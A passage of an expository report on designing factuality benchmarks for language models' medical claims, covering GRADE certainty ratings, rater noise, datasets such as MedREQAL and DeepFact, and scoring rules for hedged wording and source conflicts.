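Cases like this are common. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) found 396 medical reversals, in which new research contradicts a practice that doctors already use. This count doesn't give the error rate of high-certainty evidence, because a practice can become standard on weak evidence, as hormone therapy did. The 2024 study, in which two of 29 high-certainty results changed, comes closer to such a rate. Nussbaumer-Streit, Gartlehner and colleagues also warn, in *Increased risks of false-positive or false-negative findings are common*, that outcomes with a high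 rating often carry an increased risk of a false result.

Later evidence can also overturn a reversal. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers 1,542 randomised trials published in leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. In 68 of them, an established practice appeared to fail. Systematic reviews confirmed 20 of these reversals, refuted 4 and were inconclusive on 3, while the other 41 had no such review. A test maker who updates a label from the newest trial may therefore replace one unreliable single-source label with another.

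### Objections to ranking evidence at all

Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental than inconsistent raters. Stegenga (2013), in *Down with the Hierarchies*, argues that medicine should stop using evidence hierarchies altogether, including the latest and most sophisticated ones.

One objection is that ranking studies by design has no general justification. In *Philosophical critique exposes flaws in medical evidence hierarchies*, a Science News article about a thesis by the philosopher Christopher Blunt, Tom Siegfried points out that hierarchies rank methods, and a better method doesn't always produce better evidence.

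Blunt writes in *Are hierarchies history?* that people sometimes answer him by saying that hierarchies are a thing of the past. This is partly true of GRADE, where study design determines only the starting level of certainty. But Hartling and colleagues objected that GRADE gives the same starting level to a study that follows patients forward and adjusts for their differences as to one that looks back through old records and adjusts for nothing.

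Some empirical evidence supports checking how researchers ran a trial. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite research in which trials with inadequate or unclear randomisation exaggerated benefits by 11%, and those without clear double-blinding by 13%. But these findings don't show that all non-randomised studies should start exactly two levels lower, or that a level lost for bias should count the same as one lost for imprecision. Two bodies of evidence can both be rated "low", one because the trials were small and the other because they were badly run, and only the second gives much reason to suspect an exaggerated benefit.

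A second objection is that hierarchies undervalue knowledge of how a treatment works and where it will work. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that a trial shows a treatment worked for certain people in a certain place, and that extending the result to others requires knowing more about what made it work. In *Two Dogmas of Evidence Hierarchies*, Blunt rejects two assumptions behind all evidence hierarchies, that evidence can be appraised in isolation and that decisions based on strong evidence are the most likely to be good.

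GRADE handles part of this by lowering ratings for indirectness, as with the antibody trials and the omicron variant. However, it does not count a well-understood mechanism as a reason to raise a rating. Blunt's point about decisions matters less for a factuality test, because a test maker can ask whether a drug prevents strokes without asking whether a particular patient should take it.

The third objection is that GRADE ratings still depend on judgement, even though the process is structured. GRADE's developers largely accept this and defend the system on other grounds. In *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, Stewart, Higgins and colleagues (2015), including the leading GRADE developer Holger Schünemann, call transparency one of the system's key advantages and admit that GRADE is hard to apply without training. Brignardello-Petersen likewise describes GRADE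 as a framework for considering the limitations of evidence explicitly. On this view, GRADE isn't meant to produce a mechanical result, but it lets raters see which step they disagree on and lets readers who prefer another threshold redo the rating.

GRADE's transparency is a good defence of its ratings for clinicians, who can read the reasons behind them. It helps much less when a grader checks only whether a model's "probably" matches the label "moderate", without seeing the reasons. To benefit from that transparency, a test maker has to publish the reasons for each label and correct any label found to be faulty.

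### What rater disagreement does to a test score

An invented example gives a rough idea of the noise. Suppose that two raters choose the same one of four levels 58% of the time, as in the shoulder surgery review. Suppose also that there is a right level for each claim, that the raters err independently, and that their errors fall evenly on the other three levels. If each rater is right with probability *a*, then

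*a*² + (1 − *a*)² / 3 = 0.58

which gives *a* ≈ 0.75. One rater's labels would thus be wrong about a quarter of the time.

Model A expresses the right level of certainty for 90% of claims and model B for 60%, so those would be their scores with perfect labels. With one rater's labels, A matches on 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5% of the claims, plus the few where it makes the same mistake as the rater.

| | Perfect labels | One rater per label |
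|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 68% |
| Model B | 60% | 48% |
| Gap | 30 points | 20 points |

Model A still comes out ahead, but the test needs about three times as many questions to separate the models equally clearly. A model that was right every time would score only 75%. If three raters voted on each label, at least 84% of the labels would be right and the gap between the models would widen to about 24 points. Collecting the three votes separately may be better than having the raters discuss each case, since consensus ratings brought no improvement in the study by Mustafa and colleagues. Real raters probably miss by one level more often than by two or three, so a grader that allows for near misses would lose less information.

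Adding raters doesn't correct errors they all share. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, GRADE raters put 77% of the reviews at low or very low certainty, while users of the rival system rated only 10% that low. A model that learned one system would look badly calibrated under the other, however many raters voted. Test makers therefore need to say which system and version they used, and the question should make clear which scale will be used to judge the model's wording.

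### Why a rating is not a probability

GRADE defines certainty as how confident one can be in a claim. Raters reach one of its four levels by moving up and down from a starting point, and they never estimate how likely the claim is to be true. The ratings therefore give a test maker no basis for translating the levels into 95%, 75%, 50% and 25% and then using the Brier score.

Translating certainty ratings into probabilities could go badly wrong. In the 2024 study of updated reviews, 75% of the results with very low certainty kept their direction and significance after an update. A model that gave each of them a 25% chance of doing so would have an average Brier score of 0.44, while one that gave them a 75% chance would score 0.19. Some of the results that held up may still be false, so even the 75% doesn't measure how many are true.

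The probability that a claim is true also depends on what people knew before the trials. Suppose two new drugs each have one small trial with the same promising result. One is a close relative of a drug that already works, and the other has no plausible way of working. Both trials might receive a low rating, but the first drug is much more likely to work. A "low certainty" label means that the trials leave the matter open, so the answer "it may work" describes the evidence correctly in both cases. But a grader can't use the label to mark a model's estimate of 70% or 20% as right or wrong.

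## Writing reference answers from weighed evidence

Certainty ratings are noisy, but test makers don't have to produce their own when a current systematic review exists. They can copy the reviewers' ratings, along with enough detail to show what each rating covers.

### From a review's conclusion to an entry

Each entry should contain one conclusion about one treatment, one comparison and one outcome. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called MedEvidence that was built this way. Cochrane abstracts have a "Main results" section that states each finding in a standard form, usually with a certainty level, so annotators could turn each one into a question.

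The cholera review provides two entries for two doses of Shanchol.

| Field | One-year entry | Two-year entry |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Children and adults where cholera is common | Same |
| Comparison | Placebo or no vaccine | Same |
| Outcome | Confirmed cholera within one year | Confirmed cholera within two years |
| Direction | Fewer cases | Fewer cases |
| Size | 37% fewer (risk ratio 0.63, interval 0.47–0.85) | 64% fewer (risk ratio 0.36, interval 0.16–0.81) |
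| Certainty | High | Moderate |
| What the rating covers | The size of the effect | The size of the effect |
| Reason for lowering it | None | Unexplained gap between the trials |
| Evidence | Trials in Kolkata and Dhaka, 241,631 people | Trials in Kolkata and Dhaka, 168,540 people |
| Last search | 7 February 2023 | Same |
| Source | Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues | Same |
| Answer in words | "It reduces cases by about 37% over one year." | "It reduces cases over two years, probably by about 64%." |

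In the two-year answer, "probably" applies to the 64% figure, because the rating covers only the size of the effect. If the entry didn't record that, a grader would reward "it probably prevents some cholera", which is too cautious.

Reference answers need separate fields for direction and certainty. MedEvidence labels both "X reduces Y" and "X may reduce Y" as "lower" and records the certainty level elsewhere in the entry. A grader can then check whether a model got the direction right before checking whether it expressed the right amount of doubt. Polzak and colleagues discarded conclusions that reported a difference and then called it very uncertain. With a certainty field, a test maker could keep these conclusions and rate their certainty "very low".

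A test maker can't copy every conclusion straight into a reference answer. The cholera review also found no differences in reported side effects, but its abstract gives neither a size nor a rating for that finding. The test maker would have to look for both in the full review or leave the conclusion out.

### No difference, uncertain effect and not enough data

A review's finding of no benefit can mean any of three different things. Here are invented results for a drug's effect on deaths.

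| What the reviewers found | Reference answer | Good answer in words |
|---|---|---|
| Large trials, risk ratio 1.00 (interval 0.97–1.03) | No difference | "It makes little or no difference." |
| Small trials, risk ratio 1.00 (interval 0.50–2.00) | Uncertain effect | "The trials don't settle whether it helps or harms." |
| No trial counted deaths | Not enough data | "No trial has measured this." |

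Based on the large trials, a doctor could stop prescribing the drug. The small trials are compatible with the drug halving or doubling deaths, so they justify little beyond a larger trial. If the same reference answer covered all three cases, a model could get full marks for telling a patient that a drug doesn't work when nobody has tested it.

MedEvidence keeps the three answers separate, but its annotators recorded "no significant difference" as "no difference". The small trials in the table also found no significant difference. A test maker should check the confidence interval before copying that phrase.

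For *MedREQAL*, Vladika, Schneider and Matthes (2024) used GPT-3.5 to turn the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2018 to 2023 into 2,786 questions and label each one "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Two of the researchers checked 100 items and judged 94% of the questions and 92% of the labels correct. The most common label error merged two categories by putting negative findings with weak evidence under "not enough information".

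Six models then answered the questions from memory and had trouble with the same distinction. One review concluded that alpha-lipoic acid "probably has little or no effect" on symptoms of nerve damage in people with diabetes, which counts as "refuted". The dataset has 186 such questions, but GPT-4 answered "refuted" only 5 times and Mixtral only 3 times. Vladika and colleagues think the models confused the two categories because the conclusions in both are worded negatively.

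A test maker should also balance the labels or report results for each one separately. In MedREQAL, 74% of the questions are labeled "not enough information", so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten all six models. Mixtral had the highest accuracy, at 62.0%, and GPT-4 got 41.3%.

MedREQAL's "supported" label doesn't record how strong the evidence is. It applies to a review that found music "may be effective" for sleep in people with insomnia, and it would apply equally to a treatment that certainly works. *HealthFC* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2023), an earlier dataset by the same three researchers, avoids this problem. It contains 750 health claims that Medizin Transparent, a fact-checking website run by Cochrane Austria, had already investigated, often because a reader had asked. At least two members of the website's scientific team assess the quality of the studies,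 and a medical professional checks the summary. Each "supported" or "refuted" verdict comes with one of three levels of evidence, based on GRADE.

But 423 of the 750 claims in HealthFC have the verdict "not enough information", which has no level. That verdict covers claims that nobody has studied as well as claims whose studies are too poor to settle the matter, so a model that wrongly said there were no studies would still match the label.

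A test whose only labels are "true" and "false" can't reward justified doubt. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a fact-checking system on 95 claims with such labels. The system could answer "uncertain" and did so six times, each of which counted as an error. It was right on 97.8% of the claims it decided, but its overall accuracy was 91.6%. Some of the six doubts may have been reasonable, but we can't tell which from the labels.

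### Choosing a review and an expiry date

Two sound reviews can cover nearly the same question. A later review of cholera vaccines, *Protection from killed whole-cell cholera vaccines*, includes studies published up to 8 March 2024, thirteen months after the Cochrane reviewers' last search. It also includes observational studies, which it summarises separately from the trials, and estimates how protection changes with time since vaccination. Someone who wants the latest evidence might prefer this review, but the Cochrane abstract gives a certainty rating for each follow-up period.

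Test makers should set a rule for choosing between differing reviews before they see the conclusions, because otherwise they could pick whichever review they agree with. It seems sensible to prefer the review whose population, comparison and outcome best match the question, and to use the date of the last search as a tie-breaker. The entry can give a range if the reviews differ only in the size of the effect, but it should report any disagreement about the effect's direction.

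Summaries of reviews are riskier sources. Käypä hoito (2024), a Finnish clinical guideline service, draws on the same Cochrane review for its statement that oral cholera vaccines "appear to prevent 50 to 60%" of cases in the first two years, which it rates "B" on its own letter scale. The statement combines two vaccines and several follow-up periods. The review's figures are 37% and 64% for Shanchol and 76% for Dukoral, none of which is between 50% and 60%. A model that gave the review's exact result could therefore lose marks under a label taken from the guideline.

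Entries also go out of date. When asked whether sucrose relieves newborns' pain from a heel prick, Mixtral referred to a 2016 Cochrane review that reported "considerable uncertainty" and answered "not enough information". MedREQAL's label came from the 2023 update, which covered 55 studies and concluded that sucrose probably does reduce the pain, so Mixtral's answer was counted as wrong. If the label had come from the 2016 review, the test would have penalised a model that gave the newer result.

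Medizin Transparent rechecks its articles from time to time and changes verdicts when new studies justify it. HealthFC is a fixed copy of those verdicts, and Vladika and colleagues say it reflects knowledge only up to the end of 2022. Every entry should have a similar date, after which someone must check for a new review or a large new trial. Entries with low or very low certainty need earlier checks because their ratings change more often.

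Alternatively, the question can include the date, as in "What did trials published by February 2023 show?" The entry then stays valid unless someone finds a mistake. However, the question tests knowledge of the evidence at that time, so a model's answer must leave out any later trials.

### What the model gets to see

The same entry can test different abilities, depending on what the model is given. MedREQAL gives models only the question, so a model that answers wrongly may never have learned the finding, may have learned an old version, or may have misunderstood the evidence. MedEvidence supplies the studies behind each conclusion, so it mainly tests whether a model can weigh them. HealthFC pairs each claim with an article in which experts have already weighed the studies, so a model that sees the article mostly needs to understand what it reads.

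If a test supplies the studies, they have to contain what the reviewers relied on. Polzak and colleagues kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis. In the two-year analysis of Shanchol, the Kolkata trial has 50.8% of the weight and the Dhaka trial has 49.2%, so the question would fail this check if the available text of either trial lacked usable numbers.

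Even then, the model may have less information than the reviewers did. MedEvidence has the full text of only 114 of its 329 articles and uses abstracts for the rest. Abstracts often leave out the details that reveal a risk of bias, such as whether staff could predict the next treatment assignment, and without those details a model can hardly identify the problems that made the reviewers doubt a study.

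A model with web search might find the review and copy its conclusion. That is fine for testing whether people get good answers from a search tool, but to test how well the model weighs evidence, the test maker has to block access to the review.

### Questions that no review covers

Most questions have no systematic review. For these, the test maker has to collect sources and work out why they disagree, because the right answer depends on the reason. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sorted 458 questions into five categories and defined how a model should respond to questions in each. They ran a Google search for most questions, and each question has about nine sources on average.

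| Category | Example | Expected answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without raising doubts | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally | 115 |
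| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? | Use the most recent information | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the inaccurate sources | 5 |

Annotators separated complementary information from real conflict by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources. For example, a source saying that public transport is faster in one city is compatible with a source saying that it is slower in another. Two annotators labelled each question independently and discussed disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. Cattan and colleagues found that models often failed to respond in the expected way, but did better when prompted to consider the type of conflict first.

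The category for opinions and research outcomes is too broad for a test of weighed evidence. Cattan and colleagues use it both for matters of opinion, such as whether humans are fundamentally good, and for contradictory research findings, such as whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. A neutral summary suits the first kind of question, but it would mislead readers on the second if nine good trials supported one answer and one poor trial supported the other. Test makers should therefore give research questions their own category, in which the expected answer states which side has better support and how certain that is. The dataset also has only five misinformation questions, too few to show much about how models handle false sources.

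One way to decide between sources is to rate the credibility of their publishers. To study this, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called CONFACT, described in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false and searched Google for each. GPT-4 found sources on both sides of 611 claims, and annotators confirmed the conflict for 287. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. An Iranian news agency with a poor credibility rating supported it, and the BBC contradicted it.

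Ge and colleagues added credibility at three different stages. A system can discard sources with low credibility, tell the model about each publisher's record, or use credibility when it ranks passages:

Ranking score = relevance + β × credibility

β sets how much credibility counts toward a passage's score. Suppose one passage has a relevance of 0.8 and a credibility of 0.2, and another has 0.7 and 0.9. If β is 0, the first passage ranks higher. If β is 0.5, the scores are 0.90 and 1.15, so the second ranks higher. The researchers report that models resolved conflicts better when they used credibility well. A simple majority vote fails whenever unreliable sources outnumber reliable ones.

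However, people aren't very good at judging credibility. Annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but when a specialist rating website had flagged a misleading source as unreliable, they still called it trustworthy 69.8% of the time. A publisher's reputation is also weak evidence for a particular claim, since a good newspaper can report a bad study. So credibility is a reasonable starting point, like study design in GRADE, but someone still has to check the evidence behind each report. Two outlets that repeat the same agency story should count as one source.

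Sources may also agree on some points and disagree on others. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) records this in NatConfQA, a dataset based on claims about climate and health. Annotators confirmed that the evidence for a claim conflicted, wrote a question about it, listed the answers in the sources and marked which pairs of answers couldn't both be true. For example, 0.45°C and 0.8°C conflict as answers to how much warming greenhouse gases have caused, while "dogs", "cats" and "ferrets" can all be correct answers to which pets can test positive for the covid-19 virus.

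The dataset has 269 questions with conflicting answers and 408 without. A reviewer checked a random 40 and accepted 93% of the answers and 92% of the conflicting pairs. Graders can use these labels to detect a model that calls everything controversial. For example, four answers make six pairs. If only one pair conflicts but the model presents all six as disputed, one in six of its reported conflicts is real. The labels don't record which of two conflicting answers has better support, so someone would have to add that to make a weighed-evidence label.

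### Letting models challenge the labels

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how many mistakes people make when they weigh sources for themselves. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. The specialists proposed research questions in areas where they had published, AI agents wrote long reports on those questions, and each specialist checked sentences from the three reports they felt most confident about. A sentence counted as "supported" only if sources backed everything in it and no equally credible source contradicted it. Otherwise it was "contradictory" or "inconclusive". The specialists therefore judged each sentence against the wider literature, not just the source that the report cited.

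The test set of 621 sentences included 143 hidden check claims with known answers. The researchers had planted an error in 120 of these. One error changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300, and another swapped the findings of two studies. Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the check claims correctly.

Huang and colleagues then applied a procedure they call audit-then-score:

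1. Experts give every claim a label and, as the rounds go on, written reasons.
2. A model, the challenger, judges every claim. Where it disagrees with the label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two sets of reasons and changes the label if the challenger's are stronger.
4. The test maker publishes the corrected labels as a new version and scores the challenger against it.

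The experts acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger challenger each time. The challenger in the last two rounds was DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own fact-checking agent.

| Round | Challenger | Check claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | About 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

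In the first audited round, the model was right and the expert wrong on 28% of the check claims, and the experts corrected themselves in four fifths of these cases. The expert was right and the model wrong on another 16%, and the experts switched to the model's wrong answer in about a sixth of these cases. Both were wrong on another 11%, and none of these errors were corrected because the procedure examines only claims on which the model and the expert disagree.

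The gain is impressive, but the final figure mostly measures how well the experts spotted planted errors. Someone who rejected every check claim would have scored 84%. Some of the improvement may also have come just from looking at the claims again.

The main danger of audit-then-score is that the models under test help write the labels. Suppose a model agrees with 70 of 100 labels and challenges the other 30. If the auditor accepts 12 challenges, the model's score rises to 82. If the auditor was wrong to accept 3 of those 12, the model has gained 3 points it didn't deserve, and a rival that had those claims right loses 3. A model's own challenges can never lower its score, and it keeps its points for any wrong label it agreed with.

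This concern applies to DeepFact itself. DeepFact-Eval supplied the challenges in two rounds and then came first on the resulting test, scoring 83.4% with GPT-4.1 against 69.1% for the best rival, GPT-Researcher. SmolAgents had also supplied challenges but scored only 68.8%, so helping to write the labels doesn't guarantee a good result. Some outside evidence also supports DeepFact-Eval. Its verdicts differed from 90 of 200 labels in another dataset, ExpertQA. When experts rejudged 30 of the disputed sentences without seeing either verdict, they agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

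An auditor can also accept new evidence that answers a different question. One label in the SciFact dataset supports the claim that ADHD drugs don't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim, and Huang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to newer studies with longer follow-up. But those studies found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease as a broader category, including high blood pressure. The original label may still be correct for serious events. If each entry names its outcome, an auditor is more likely to notice the difference.

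Huang and colleagues propose several safeguards. The test maker keeps a public record of changes, each score is listed with the version of the labels used, and hidden check claims show whether the labels are getting worse. Experts also re-audit the labels once updates have changed more than 5% of them. Requiring a human and a model to agree on each change made little difference (88% with the requirement and 86% without it in round 2, then 90.2% with it and 90.9% without it in round 3).

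The researchers plan to let models do most of the auditing in future, partly because the dataset took more than 400 hours of expert work. That would increase the danger, since a challenger and an auditor that are similar models may make the same mistakes. A test maker can reduce it by hiding from the auditor which reasons support the current label and which come from the challenger. Scoring each model against the labels as they stood before its own challenges, and using those challenges only to score other models, would also help.

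## Scoring a hedged answer against a certainty level

A certainty level in a reference answer is useful only if the grader knows which wordings match it. GRADE guidance by Santesso and colleagues helps writers of systematic reviews choose words based on the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence, and a grader can apply it in reverse.

| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Little or no effect |
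|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | X results in a large reduction | X reduces falls | X reduces falls slightly | X results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | X probably results in a large reduction | X probably reduces falls | X probably reduces falls slightly | X probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | X may result in a large reduction | X may reduce falls | X may reduce falls slightly | X may result in little to no difference |
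| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | Same | Same | Same |

"Likely" can replace "probably", and "the evidence suggests" can replace "may". When certainty is very low, writers can also state the direction of an effect, as in "X may reduce falls, but the evidence is very uncertain".

The team tested earlier versions of these statements in a 2018 survey, which 110 people answered. Most (72%) were methodologists who work on reviews or guidelines, and only 13% described themselves as readers of reviews. The results leave out 19 respondents who belonged to the project. For low-certainty evidence, 52% found "likely" unacceptable, 50% found "appears" unacceptable and 57% found "suggests" unacceptable. The team had planned to revise any statement that more than 40% found unacceptable. It dropped "appears" but kept "suggests", the least accepted of the three, apparently because some comments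 favoured it. It also kept "may", despite complaints that it was vague.

Nearly half of these specialists therefore accepted "likely" for evidence that the final guidance describes with "may". It seems fairer to give a model that makes the same choice partial credit than no credit.

### Direction, size and certainty

One of Santesso and colleagues' examples is that hip protectors probably reduce the risk of hip fractures slightly. The direction is fewer fractures, the size is small but important, and the certainty is moderate. A grader can check each of these separately. For certainty, it can count how many levels the model's wording is from the label:

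Certainty score = 1 − (distance in levels) / 3

The largest possible distance is three levels, so scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model's answer | Direction | Size | Certainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They probably reduce hip fractures slightly." | Right | Right | 1.00 |
| "They reduce hip fractures slightly." | Right | Right | 0.67 |
| "They may greatly reduce hip fractures." | Right | Wrong | 0.67 |
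| "They probably increase hip fractures." | Wrong | Not scored | Not scored |

The grader should score certainty only when the direction is right. Otherwise the last answer, which gets the direction wrong, would get full marks for certainty because it says "probably". The exception is evidence of very low certainty, for which GRADE accepts a statement without a direction.

A grader can score the size of the effect only if the question specifies the population, because the same relative reduction in risk prevents more fractures in a population with a higher baseline risk.

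Santesso and colleagues judge the size of an effect by its point estimate and account for the width of the confidence interval in the certainty rating. Suppose a treatment is estimated to raise quality of life by 1.5 points (confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2), and 1 point is an important change. If the certainty is low, the right statement is that the treatment "may increase quality of life", even though the interval includes zero.

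When reviewers hesitate between two certainty levels, Santesso and colleagues allow the wording for either one. The label should therefore record the hesitation, and the grader should give full marks for either wording.

### An example with four claims

Suppose a test has four claims, one at each certainty level, and every model gets the direction of each claim right. One model states every claim without hedging, another always says "may", and a third matches its wording to the evidence.

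| Certainty of the evidence | Always flat | Always "may" | Matches the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Moderate | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Low | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Very low | 0.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The model that always uses "may" scores 0.67 without assessing the strength of the evidence, and one that always uses "probably" would get the same score. "May" does well because it is near the middle of the scale, so it is never very wrong.

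The problem is worse with a realistic mix of claims. Starck and Boutron counted the certainty ratings in Cochrane reviews, and most were low or very low. On a test with the same mix, always saying "may" scores about 0.77 and never hedging scores 0.35. A model that scored 0.75 would look fairly good but would do worse than a program that says "may" in every answer.

Test makers should therefore report the score of the best constant answer next to each model's score. They can also rescale the scores so that the best constant answer gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1:

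Adjusted score = (model's score − best constant score) / (1 − best constant score)

A raw score of 0.85 becomes about 0.35 on the realistic mix and 0.55 on a test with equal numbers of claims at each certainty level. Using equal numbers therefore lowers the score a model can get by always hedging, although finding enough high-certainty claims takes some searching.

Test makers who consider overclaiming worse than excessive caution may double the penalty for wording that is too strong. In the four-claim example, this lowers the flat model's score from 0.50 to 0, but the "may" model's score only from 0.67 to 0.58. The heavier penalty might be justified where overclaiming is dangerous, but it increases the advantage of constant hedging over flat statements.

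A weak baseline can hide a failure. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or phrase for that probability. In a separate query, they asked each model to turn its phrase back into a number. If the second number were random, it would differ from the original by 33 points on average, and all 19 models did better than that. But a model that always answered 50 would be off by only 25 points on average, and four of the 19 did worse than that.

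### Do the hedges follow the evidence?

Test makers also need to measure whether a model's wording gets stronger as the evidence does. They can take every pair of claims with different certainty levels and calculate how often the model uses stronger wording for the better-supported claim, counting a tie as half. A model that words every claim equally strongly scores 0.50, because every pair is a tie. This order score works like the C-index that Gartlehner and colleagues used for GRADE ratings.

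| Model | Certainty score | Order score | Order score without the high-certainty claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "may" | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flat for high certainty, "may" for the rest | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| One level too cautious wherever possible | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Matches the evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The overcautious model has a lower certainty score than the model that either states findings flatly or says "may", but it makes finer distinctions between levels of certainty. A developer could probably correct most of its error by telling it to be bolder. An instruction like that would not help the other model, because it treats moderate, low and very low certainty alike.

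The last column is there because a model can get a good order score just by separating hedged answers from plain ones. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) found this problem when comparing models' hedges with the models' own confidence. The study ranked each model's hedges by average confidence and checked whether the ranking stayed the same across 11 datasets. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the average rank correlation was 0.86 when unhedged answers counted as a category and 0.39 without them. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Most of the apparent consistency in these two models came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged answers.

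### Calibration measures that reward exaggerated doubt

Numerical forecasts have a similar problem. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that some calibration measures reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty.

A common calibration measure can give a forecaster a perfect score for hiding what they know. It groups days by forecast and, for each group, takes the difference between the number of rainy days and the number the forecasts implied. In a two-day example, the true chance of rain on Monday is 50%, the forecaster says so, and it rains. The forecaster knows that Tuesday will be dry. If they truthfully say 0% for Tuesday, Monday is alone in the 50% group, with one rainy day where the forecast implied half a day, so the error is 0.5. If they say 50% for Tuesday as well, that group has one rainy day out of two, as the forecasts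 implied, and the error is 0.

The Brier score doesn't have this flaw, because it gives a penalty of 0.25 for the unwarranted doubt about Tuesday. But calibration measures remain popular because they show whether stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

Qiao and Zhao propose a measure called step calibration error. If *p* is the forecast for an event and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

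Step calibration error = the largest value, over all thresholds α, of |Σ(*x* − *p*)|, where the sum covers the forecasts with *p* ≤ α

By itself, this gives the same errors of 0.5 and 0 in the weather example. The remedy is to average the error over random subsets of the events. The two days have four possible subsets, including the empty one. The truthful forecaster has an error of 0.5 on the two subsets that contain Monday, and the other forecaster has an error of 0.5 on the two that contain a single day. Both average 0.25, so the false doubt no longer gives a lower error.

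Qiao and Zhao prove that when events are independent, telling the truth under this averaged measure is within a constant factor of the best strategy. They also prove that without some random variation in the true probabilities, no measure can at once encourage truthful forecasts, give low error to good forecasts and protect everyone who acts on them.

### ConflictScore

Some tests have no certainty ratings, only documents that disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an answer reflects that disagreement. A language model splits the answer into simple claims and, for each claim, judges whether each document supports it, contradicts it or is irrelevant. Older metrics often count a claim as supported if any document supports it, so they miss the documents that contradict it.

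There are two scores, and lower is better for both. For each claim, let *s* be the number of documents that support it and *c* the number that contradict it.

ConflictScore-Count = share of claims with *s* ≥ 1 and *c* ≥ 1

ConflictScore-Ratio = average of *c* / (*s* + *c*) over all claims

Suppose an answer makes two claims. Three documents support the first and one contradicts it, while four support the second and none contradict it. The count score is 1/2 = 0.5, and the ratio score is (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125.

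A document counts as support even if it supports only part of a claim, which gives models a reason to mention exceptions. For example, a page about severe allergies conflicts with "Everyone should be vaccinated" but partly supports "Most people should be vaccinated, but some with severe allergies should not." Pages that recommend vaccination also partly support the second claim.

The method detects conflicts well. On 2,293 claims with sets of documents, Gemini-3.5-Flash correctly identified whether the documents conflicted 93.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues inspected 50 of the errors and blamed 28 on wrong or outdated labels in the original datasets.

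Three models then wrote short reports from conflicting documents. Instructions to hedge and acknowledge conflicts hardly changed the scores. The most detailed instructions lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's count score from 0.513 to 0.502 and raised Qwen3-32B's from 0.539 to 0.558. The metric may partly explain why the changes were so small. Its splitting step can turn a statement that one source found a benefit and another found none into two one-sided claims, each of which counts as conflicted.

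ConflictScore was more useful as feedback. Four models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, using search results. They were then told which of their claims conflicted with those results and answered again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Search results only | With instructions to consider the evidence | With ConflictScore feedback |
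|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9 | 86.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2 |

Feedback beat instructions alone by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Some of this gain may have come from having a second attempt. But among questions with conflicts, Gemini corrected 74% of its 50 wrong answers and made about 3% of its 171 right answers wrong, so it wasn't changing answers at random.

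The main weakness of the contradiction ratio is that it counts every document equally. Suppose one careful meta-analysis supports a claim and nine weak web pages contradict it. The ratio is 9 / (1 + 9) = 0.9, which is a very bad score for a well-supported claim. The opposite claim gets 0.1, so a model would score better by agreeing with the nine pages.

Similarly, on TruthfulQA, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After the feedback, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents said that chewing gum was illegal.

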